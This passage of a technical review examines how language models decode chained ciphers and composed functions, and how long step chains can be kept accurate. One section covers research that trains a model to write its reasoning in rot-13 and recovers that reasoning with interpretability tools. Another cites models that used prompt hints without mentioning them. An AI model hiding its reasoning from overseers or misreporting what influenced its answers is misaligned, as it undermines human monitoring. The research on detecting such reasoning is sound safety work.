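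Gemma behaved differently with base64. The lens showed neither the English word nor pieces of it, and the network went straight to the first two characters of the answer. That fits the suggestion that Gemma had memorized the base64 forms of common words.

These observations cover a narrow range of tasks. Most of Llama's correct answers were in leetspeak, none involved more than one stage, and all 15 words were common. Because Gross and colleagues left out wrong answers, their results don't show whether the same sequence also occurs when a model fails. They also describe typical patterns without reporting how often each occurred.

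The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour by computing the average difference between activations for rot-13 text and for English text, and adding it to layers 7 to 14 of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered other prompts. If this difference represented the rule for rot-13, the model should have replied in rot-13. It sometimes did, but it also replied in Swahili, Welsh, Greek and other languages. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, differences computed from rot-7 and rot-21 text mostly produced rot-13 when the prompt involved a cipher. These differences seem to represent something closer to "unusual text" than to a particular shift. In Qwen and Gemma, such changes either had little effect or produced mostly random output.

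In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which models decode words and then answer a question. They took multiple-choice questions, encoded up to five words in each using codes based on Morse or emoji, and included the code table in the prompt. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they added up the logit-lens probabilities of the decoded words and, separately, of the possible answers. The total for the decoded words peaked in earlier layers than the total for the answers.

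We would expect this from a model that decodes first and answers second. However, the rest of each question was in plain English, so a model could guess some of the encoded words from context. The totals also counted fragments such as "wa" for "water", which begin many other words. With five encoded words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its curves may be weak evidence of how a network successfully combines the two parts.

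### Reading rot-13 reasoning from the activations

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) applied the lens to much longer texts. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in rot-13 and its final answer in English, using about 85,500 of the model's own responses with the reasoning converted to rot-13.

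They then asked 50 questions about state capitals, each describing a famous person instead of naming the state. In one, the person was the first American woman to fly in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California, where she was born. In its enciphered reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

While the model was writing a word in rot-13, the logit lens often showed the English version of that word. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks used this to reconstruct whole passages without knowing the cipher:

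1. Take the most likely token from the lens at each position, and drop repeats.
2. Ask a small language model to turn the resulting list into readable English.
3. Ask a larger model to compare the result with the true reasoning.

Text from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped, but keeping only tokens to which the lens gave a high probability helped considerably.

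The network apparently chose an English word first and enciphered it in its upper layers, much as Llama did with leetspeak. But Fang and Marks's training method may have encouraged this, because it makes only limited changes to a network. The easiest solution may have been to keep reasoning in English and add a translation step near the top. They note that if a model developed a code through reinforcement learning, it might not keep English in its middle layers. The experiment also did not alter the activations, so it can't show whether the English words caused the rot-13 output.

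### Correct answers with no visible intermediate value

Other networks reach correct answers with no sign of the intermediate value. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only at two-step problems that Llama 3 3B had answered correctly, both as a whole and step by step. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens did not show the director at any layer.

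In 82% of the examples, the signal for the intermediate value was either strong or nearly absent. Its strength on a task was only weakly related to the model's accuracy. It could differ even between two versions of the same sum, depending on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

The most likely explanation is that the way the model represents the input and the answer can let it skip the intermediate step. If adding one fixed list of numbers to the embeddings of most film titles gives a result close to the right birth years, the network can go straight from title to year. Across tasks, the better such a fixed step worked, the weaker the signal for the intermediate value (r² = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). A network can learn such a step only for relations that occur in its training data, which is another reason to use a fresh random table in a cipher test.

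In one of the tasks, which was close to a chained cipher, the model had to drop the last letter of a word and reverse the rest, so that *responsible* becomes *lbisnopser*. Llama 3 3B succeeded too rarely for Khandelwal and Pavlick to include it in their main analysis.

### Answers that appear before the steps

If a network worked through a chain in order, the intermediate values should appear in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, using questions that combine up to four facts. It used Patchscopes, which copies the activations for one token into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe what they contain.

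With two facts, the intermediate name became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the name first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. With four facts, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers retrieve many associated facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in the higher layers selects the relevant one. The network can retrieve a likely answer from the words of a long question before it has worked through the steps.

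To see whether these early answers matter, they added noise to the question's subject and copied the resulting activations, one position and layer at a time, into an otherwise normal run. They measured the effect as

effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, altered run)

In GPT-J, changes in the lower layers at the end of the question had a larger effect than changes at the subject, especially in questions with more facts. In Llama 3 8B, they had a much smaller effect than changes at the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to rely more on early associations. Both models are small and old by current standards. Descriptions from the lowest layers can also be unreliable, although the team checked its results with filters.

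A cipher test with random plaintext would remove association as a source of early answers. The network has no basis for linking JDV to KVB until it applies the key and the table, so an early signal for K would be much harder to explain that way.

### Changing the activations

The strongest evidence that a network uses a value comes from replacing the value and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, a method called *activation patching*. Suppose a model gives the German opposite of "hot" in one run and the Spanish opposite of "big" in another. If the middle-layer activations in the first run contain "cold", copying them into the second run should push the answer towards *frío*, the Spanish word for "cold".

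Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with many pairs of words. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score of the Spanish word for the transplanted opposite rose by 0.20, so the network was using the English opposite to some extent. But the score of the German answer from the first run also rose, by 0.24, so the copied activations carried more than the intermediate word. The effects were smaller for questions about companies.

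In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used a similar method to study what models do with filler tokens. They tested two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task, including adding two atomic numbers (such as those of tungsten and carbon), finding a letter in the name of a city or element, and solving a system of equations with invented variable names. The filler was a row of dots, numbers or letters, and the models had to answer immediately after it. In the equations task, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

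The logit lens showed intermediate values at the filler tokens, which were a row of dots. When DeepSeek V3 added numbers from two facts, the first number appeared early in the row and the second later. If the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. If it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was not. These intermediate values distinguish a failure to recall the facts from a failure to combine them, which a wrong final answer alone cannot do.

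Brauer and colleagues also recovered these values without knowing what to look for. Their program collected the tokens that stood out in the activations for each problem. When the model had answered correctly, the right values were among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model chose from the top 50 candidates, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%. Part of this gain came from related words in the list, such as the names of elements. In a control that kept only the numbers, the success rate for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%.

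One experiment tested whether the model used the values by pairing questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, one question added 93 to Mozart's age at death (35), giving 128, and another added 93 to a fact with the value 77, giving 170. The stored activations from the second question's filler tokens were then copied into the first question. If the model reads the fact from those tokens, the copy should move its answer from 128 towards 170.

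Copying in activations from another question usually moved the model toward that question's answer, but rarely far enough for the model to give it. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. In the equations task, it rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases. More often, the copied activations made the model's answer wrong without producing the other question's answer.

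The position of each value also mattered. In sums of two facts with 50 dots, copying only the 12 token positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole row. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the readable numbers, at least in tasks that break down into a few clearly defined values.

The activations also help explain why filler improves accuracy even though it adds no layers. Without filler, the last position took its information directly from the question. With filler, much of its attention moved to the filler tokens, which in turn drew on the question. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as without filler, but were spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the network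 more positions in which to do the same computation, while written steps change how the computation proceeds.

### Shifts inside the network

Weekday arithmetic resembles a shift cipher more closely than any of these tasks do, because adding days works mod 7 just as shifting letters works mod 26. Serval (2026) tested whether shifts of this kind combine inside a network in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* The main model was SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers.

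For each shift b, Serval fitted a simple map from the activations for one day to those for the day b places later:

A_b(z) = M_b z + c_b

Here z is a 64-number summary of the activations, M_b is a matrix and c_b is a fixed list of numbers. Serval then changed the activations while the model answered a question about a single shift. From layer 28, this moved the answer by the right number of days in 64% to 73% of cases, compared with 9% to 21% for maps fitted to mismatched pairs of days.

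The maps also combined correctly. Applying the one-day map and then the two-day map moved the answer by three days in 63% to 67% of cases, as often as a map fitted directly to three-day shifts did. Applying the one-day map seven times, which should return to the same day, left the prediction unchanged in 83% to 90% of cases.

The results show that the network arranges the seven possible answers in an orderly way, but not that it decodes two shifts by applying one such map after the other. SmolLM3 answered 96% of questions with one shift correctly, but only 36% of those with two. When Serval applied the maps to questions with two shifts, they worked better than maps for the wrong shift but often made correct answers wrong. Without an introductory sentence in the prompt, accuracy fell from 32% to between 13% and 23%. On single shifts, moving the activations from one weekday's average to another's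 worked nearly as well as the maps. Serval calls the maps "a partially causal linear summary, not the model's own mechanism".

A value can also remain readable after the maps stop combining. When a prompt only mentioned a day, a linear readout at layer 24 still explained 77% of the variation between days. At that layer, applying the maps for two shifts in turn predicted their combined effect with an error equal to 55% of the total change, compared with 2% at layer 3.

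Rearrangements were harder to read from the model's activations than shifts were. In another task, the prompt described three objects on a shelf that swapped places or rotated, a small version of the cup problem. A linear readout of the final token recovered the arrangement poorly at every layer. The model may store the arrangement in another form or at other tokens, so this result doesn't prove that it fails to track the objects.

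Even interventions can give unstable results. Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that copying activations from a later layer to an earlier one could correct up to 66% of a model's wrong two-hop answers. The layers that follow can then use a fact that was originally retrieved too late. Serval tried the same method on weekday questions in several runs. In each run, the method seemed to help for some pair of layers, but the pair was not always the same. A researcher who tests many pairs should therefore confirm the best one on new questions.

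### Written steps need testing too

A chain of thought shows intermediate strings, but the final answer does not have to depend on them. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, 14.5% of correct answers came after at least one wrong intermediate state. GPT-4 also turned many sets of incorrectly decoded rot-13 letters into the correct word.

A written explanation can also leave out what influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models used hints that the researchers had put in the prompt. In many settings, the models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. In a cipher test, a model that recognizes a familiar ciphertext could similarly write plausible steps towards an answer it has already found.

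There is also good evidence that models use what they write. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed when it had to print asterisks instead of letters, and Qwen3-8B continued from a false count after Serval secretly added 10 to it. Pan and colleagues describe research that found a possible mechanism, in which parts of the attention system focus on the model's earlier output and carry the latest result forward. A model that writes wrong steps before a right answer may therefore still have used some of the letters it wrote and corrected others.

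Researchers can test this by editing what the model has written. Suppose a model has decoded JDV to MCQ and is about to use the table. The researcher changes M to N and lets the model continue. If the answer now begins with the letter that N stands for, the model used the written string. If it still begins with K, the letter that M stands for, the model may have decoded J again, or it may have found K before it wrote anything. Removing JDV and the key from the context before the model continues would prevent it from decoding J again.

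## Ways to keep long chains accurate

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 30% chance of correctly applying three substitution tables to a whole 40-letter message. To raise that chance, a user can change how the model writes the string or have it attempt each step several times. A developer can train the model on chains, and a program can take over some or all of the steps.

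### One labelled symbol at a time

A model that writes each letter on its own line doesn't have to join letters into tokens until the end, and a number beside each letter shows where it belongs. For the Vigenère ciphertext FOZGCM with the key DOG, the working might look like this:

| Position | Ciphertext | Key | Plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | D | C |
| 2 | O | O | A |
| 3 | Z | G | T |
| 4 | G | D | D |
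| 5 | C | O | O |
| 6 | M | G | G |

If the model drops the O, the table is one row short. Without the numbers, the working would not show the mistake. o1-preview also used a numbered column to recover from the miscount described in the introduction.

Raju and Netrapalli tested labels on multiplication. They attribute errors to attention that strays to irrelevant tokens, so a distinctive label on each digit should help a model find the right one. Their prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, in which every digit comes with a power of x that marks its place. For example, 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and 52 becomes 5x + 2. The product of the two is

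35x⁴ + 54x³ + 46x² + 57x + 18

and setting x = 10 gives 409,188. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than with the ordinary one, and it also overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had the ordinary prompt.

The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt also changed the method. In ordinary long multiplication, a model carries digits as it goes, but the polynomial method leaves all the carrying to the end. Adding labels to a task whose method stays the same, such as reversing a list, would test their effect more cleanly.

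Labels lengthen the output. If each line takes about eight tokens, 120 labelled look-ups take nearly 1,000 tokens, many times the length of the answer. Labels should help most with lost, repeated or swapped letters, but they don't help when the model uses the wrong letter pair. In tests by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote one letter per line and still got most words wrong.

### Voting on each step

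A model can also attempt each look-up three times and keep the majority answer. If the error rate of one attempt is ε and the attempts are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two attempts are wrong:

error after voting = 3ε² − 2ε³

If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, taking the majority of three votes at each step reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Over 120 steps, this raises task accuracy from 30% to 96%. Five votes reduce the error rate per step to about 0.001%.

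Voting on complete answers helps much less. A single wrong look-up makes the complete answer wrong, and runs usually go wrong in different places, so three runs may produce no majority. The table compares the methods, assuming that wrong complete answers never match and that ties are broken at random.

| Method, at 99% step accuracy | Work compared with one run | Accuracy over 120 steps | Accuracy over 1,200 steps |
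|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Three complete answers | 3 | 36% | 0.0006% |
| Three votes on each step | 3 | 96% | 70% |
| Five votes on each step | 5 | 99.9% | 99% |

Repeating the whole chain more times would eventually work, because correct runs all produce the same string while the wrong strings vary. In ten runs of a 120-step chain, the right answer appears at least twice about 85% of the time. For a 1,200-step chain, though, it would take about 350,000 runs on average to get the right answer twice.

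In a chain of substitution tables, no letter depends on its neighbours, so a majority vote across three complete answers can choose the letter at each position separately. This gives 90% accuracy for the 40-letter message. The method fails when a run drops a character, because that run's later letters no longer line up with those of the other runs.

All of these figures depend on errors being independent. Suppose a model gets 119 of the look-ups right every time but misreads one particular letter in 60% of its attempts. A single run then succeeds 40% of the time. Taking three votes per step lowers that to 35%, and taking 101 lowers it to about 2%, because more votes make the wrong letter more likely to win the majority. The moves that models repeatedly got wrong in Checkers Jumping were errors of this kind. These moves differed between models, so votes from several models might help where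 more votes from one model would not.

Repeated attempts also need some randomness, because if the software always picks the most likely token, the model will give much the same answer each time, right or wrong. But random choices can also introduce errors, as they did when GPT-4 decoded rot-13.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the paper's system, MAKER, got every move right. The accuracy of reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer had collapsed at around eight disks.

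MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a program copies into the next prompt. No call includes the earlier history, so a long context and the old mistakes in it can't affect the model's answer.

The number of votes is not fixed in advance. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

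1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99%, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 120 look-ups, a lead of two votes gives 98.8% accuracy and takes just over two calls per step on average, because the first two votes usually agree. Always taking three votes uses more calls and is less accurate.

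Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, after measuring the error rates and prices of several models. They estimated that it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. They required a lead of three votes, so the run took at least 3.1 million calls.

Giving each call more moves would have been far more expensive. Votes count only if they match exactly, and long sequences rarely do. In their cost formula, a call that covers m steps raises the total by a factor of about

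1 / pᵐ⁻¹

At 99% accuracy per step, the factor is 1.1 for 10 steps per call, 2.7 for 100, and about 23,000 for 1,000. These figures ignore small changes in the lead required.

Errors were partly correlated, even with such short prompts, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The program therefore discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format, instead of trying to repair it. This made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves in the whole run, and without the filter there were many more.

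MAKER shows that a weak model can be extremely reliable when each step is small and the prompt contains all the information needed for that step. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. A program also ran the loop and passed the current position from one step to the next, so the model didn't have to do several things that are hard for models.

If a cipher used the same design, a program would pick out each letter, send it to the model with the table, and put the reply in the letter's place. A program that can do this could just as easily look up the letter itself. The method makes more sense for steps that no program can do, if someone can split the task into small pieces whose answers can be compared. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models split the task, on multiplication of large numbers, but describe the results only as promising.

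### Carrying state through 196 calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave a model the job that MAKER leaves to a program. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, work through MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint called a *digest*. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 rounds. Changing one bit of any of these numbers scrambles everything that follows, so a model can't guess the digest from a nearly correct calculation.

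In the main test, ordinary programs did the arithmetic. The model had to call them in the right order and copy the four numbers from one call to the next:

1. Two calls prepare the message and the starting numbers.
2. Each round takes three calls. They fetch the round's constants, combine three of the four numbers, and mix the result with the fourth number and a piece of the message.
3. After each round, the model itself moves the four numbers to their new places. The new value goes into the second place, and the others shift along.
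4. Two calls after the last round produce the digest.

That makes 196 dependent calls. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, because the model looped or stopped early, or Pai and Xian broke off a development run. If these count as failures, the success rate is 20%. If the error rate were constant across calls, a 62% success rate would imply 99.75% accuracy per call, and a 20% success rate would imply 99.2%. Since some of the 71 runs were not fair attempts, the true figure probably lies between the two. On another provider's servers, only two of 73 runs of the same model produced a digest, and both were wrong.

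The failures clustered in parts of the chain. Nearly half of the 71 runs without a digest stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong places after a round, which resembles the swapped letters in DeepSeek-R1's rot-3 answers. Other runs left out a call or repeated one.

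Success also depended on whether the software returned the model's reasoning to it at each turn. When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. It still failed when they moved the same text to the visible part of its earlier replies. They conclude that the model uses its reasoning channel as working memory. The model may instead have failed because it was trained with its reasoning in one particular place, and the altered transcripts didn't match that format.

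This result seems to conflict with the running-total test of Sinha and colleagues, in which Qwen3 models did well although the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. Each earlier reply in that test contained a simple total, whereas the MD5 transcript contains hundreds of similar large numbers, and the reasoning may help the model keep track of which one comes next. Anyone who builds a long chain from separate calls should test it both with and without the reasoning from earlier turns.

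In a harder version, other copies of gpt-oss-120b replaced the programs and did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three attempts. Their typical mistake was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large. Voting removed nearly all of these. Pai and Xian report that the models could then compute a digest without a program doing any exact arithmetic, but they give no success rate for this version.

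When these runs failed, the cause was nearly always the copy of the model that carried the numbers. It worked alone, so no vote could correct it. Correcting every wrong arithmetic result did not prevent these failures either, so voting on the calculations does not fix errors in copying, ordering and counting. A small program that stores the four numbers and the current round would remove most of these errors, much as reminders of the true count corrected Qwen3-8B in Serval's test.

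### Training on composed functions

Prompts, votes and programs leave the model unchanged. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change the model by teaching it to chain operations. They used 25 string functions, including a letter shift, reversal, sorting and vowel removal, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

In the first phase of training, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems that each used one function and included its code. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers with the code removed, so it had to learn what each function name stood for. In the second phase, the model saw only the names, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting the final string right on problems that combined two functions. The team tested the model on combinations of functions that they had left out of the second phase.

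After this training, the model solved 64% of problems with two functions, about 30% of those with three and 15% of those with four, although it had never practised on more than two. Before, it had solved about 5% with three functions and 1% with four. Two comparisons help explain the gain:

- **Reinforcement learning on single functions.** The model reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% with two and near zero with three or more.
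- **Fine-tuning on correct answers to two-function problems.** Accuracy was only 15% with two functions and never exceeded 2.6% with three.

On problems with three functions, the other models mostly ignored one of the functions or misunderstood how they were nested. The model trained on combinations no longer ignored any, but 55% of its answers failed because it carried out a single function wrongly. With a constant error rate per function, its 64% accuracy on two functions would imply 51% on three and 41% on four, but its actual accuracy fell faster. Some of the functions make the string longer, which leaves more text to process in later steps.

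In several other experiments, practice on separate operations was not enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills did well on each skill but showed little ability to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on whole sequences of operations improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the lengths in the training data but much worse on longer problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on longer problems, though their accuracy still fell with length.

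Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to chain operations or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the earlier fine-tuning included some two-part problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had practised only single functions before reinforcement learning.

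One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. A model that can do single functions will sometimes get two in a row right by chance, but rarely five. Shin and colleagues found this problem when they trained a small transformer on chains of one and two of Yuan and colleagues' functions, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward, even when they doubled the number of attempts.

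Shin and colleagues got around this by having the model build its own training data. The model carried out the five operations one at a time, using each answer as the next input, and then trained on the resulting chains. Only 77% of these chains ended in the correct string, but a short round of training on them was enough for the model to get some complete chains right. Reinforcement learning then steadily improved the model. The faulty examples did limited harm because the later rewards depended on the true answers.

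Without the later rewards, mistakes in the model's own examples matter much more. Shin and colleagues trained two models to find routes through connected rooms. The model that started out solving 79.9% of single rooms solved 19.4% of problems with 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training on its own combined routes. The model that started at 99.4% solved 80.9% after the same number of rounds.

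Training on chains may also help less with operations that those chains did not include. A model that learned to chain text-processing commands was 88% accurate when every command had appeared in its training chains, but 46% accurate when none had, even though it had practised each of those commands separately. A model trained on chains of shifts and reversals might therefore do much worse when a chain includes base64.

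How a problem's steps are arranged may matter too. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned to combine arithmetic operations in shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones. Each stage of a chained cipher depends on the one before, so its arrangement is as lopsided as possible.

Training requires access to the model's weights, a supply of problems with checkable answers and a lot of computing power, but the trained model needs no extra calls or votes. The accuracies in these experiments are low for practical use, but the models are small, and none of the studies combined training with voting.

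### Letting a program carry out the stages

For ciphers with stated rules, code is usually the best remedy. Four lines of Python undo the three stages of V0RG:

```python
import base64
s = base64.b64decode("V0RG").decode()
s = s[::-1]
s = "".join(chr((ord(c) - 65 - 3) % 26 + 65) for c in s)
```

The variable s holds WDF after the second line, FDW after the third and CAT after the fourth. Writing the program takes the same effort for a message of 4,000 letters as for one of four. If the model writes a correct program 97% of the time, its accuracy is 97% at both lengths, apart from any errors in copying the message. In tests by Musawi and Lu, GPT-4o could already write working functions for single shifts.

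Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured the difference in stronger models. Their task uses a formula with many terms, each of which is 1 only if four particular bits of the input are all 1. The formula's value is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and must find the next term.

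To do so, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example, remove that contribution and find which bits explain the rest. With 127 known terms and 32 examples, this can take up to 4,064 small calculations. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Correct answers | 15 known terms | 127 known terms | 255 known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without code | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
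| GPT-5.6 Sol with code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without code | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Both models used high reasoning effort, so written reasoning alone did not prevent the collapse. Every question supplied a correct list of earlier terms, so the scores show how accuracy on a single question falls as the question requires more work, without errors carried over from earlier questions.

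Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program helps even if nothing runs it, and found that the benefit came from running the code. Two small Qwen3 reasoning models first used code on a problem with 31 known terms. The researchers then left the working program and its output in the context, switched off execution and asked for the next term. Both models scored below 0.5%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

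Code helped small models without reasoning training, but they still got worse as the number of known terms grew. Among the reasoning models, the smaller one often had to run and correct its program several times, while the larger one usually needed only one run.

A model that writes code to decode a message makes different errors from one that decodes step by step. The code may undo the stages in the wrong order, shift forward instead of back, or shift digits that should stay unchanged. Any of these mistakes usually spoils the whole message, and rerunning the program repeats it. The model may also miscopy the ciphertext into the program, such as by writing VORG for V0RG.

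Storing the text outside the model's context avoids the copying problem. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies software that stores a long text as a variable in a program. The model reads only small parts of the text and writes code to process the rest. That code can also send short pieces to other copies of the model when a step requires judgement, such as classifying a question.

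Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work this way on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones, probably because a loop over 3,000 pieces looks almost the same as a loop over 30. A model that directly read the whole text improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. The other copies can still make errors on the pieces they receive, so this method needs voting or some other check wherever a program can't do the step.

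Ciphers are unusually well suited to checking, because anyone who knows the rules can encode the answer again and compare the result with the ciphertext. If the ciphertext is V0RG, encoding the answer CAT with rot-3, reversal and base64 must reproduce it, so a program can detect a wrong letter without knowing the correct message. The check takes very little computation, but it can miss a misread rule if the model also does the encoding. A model that mistakes rot-3 for rot-4 in both directions decodes V0RG to BZS, then encodes BZS back to V0RG.
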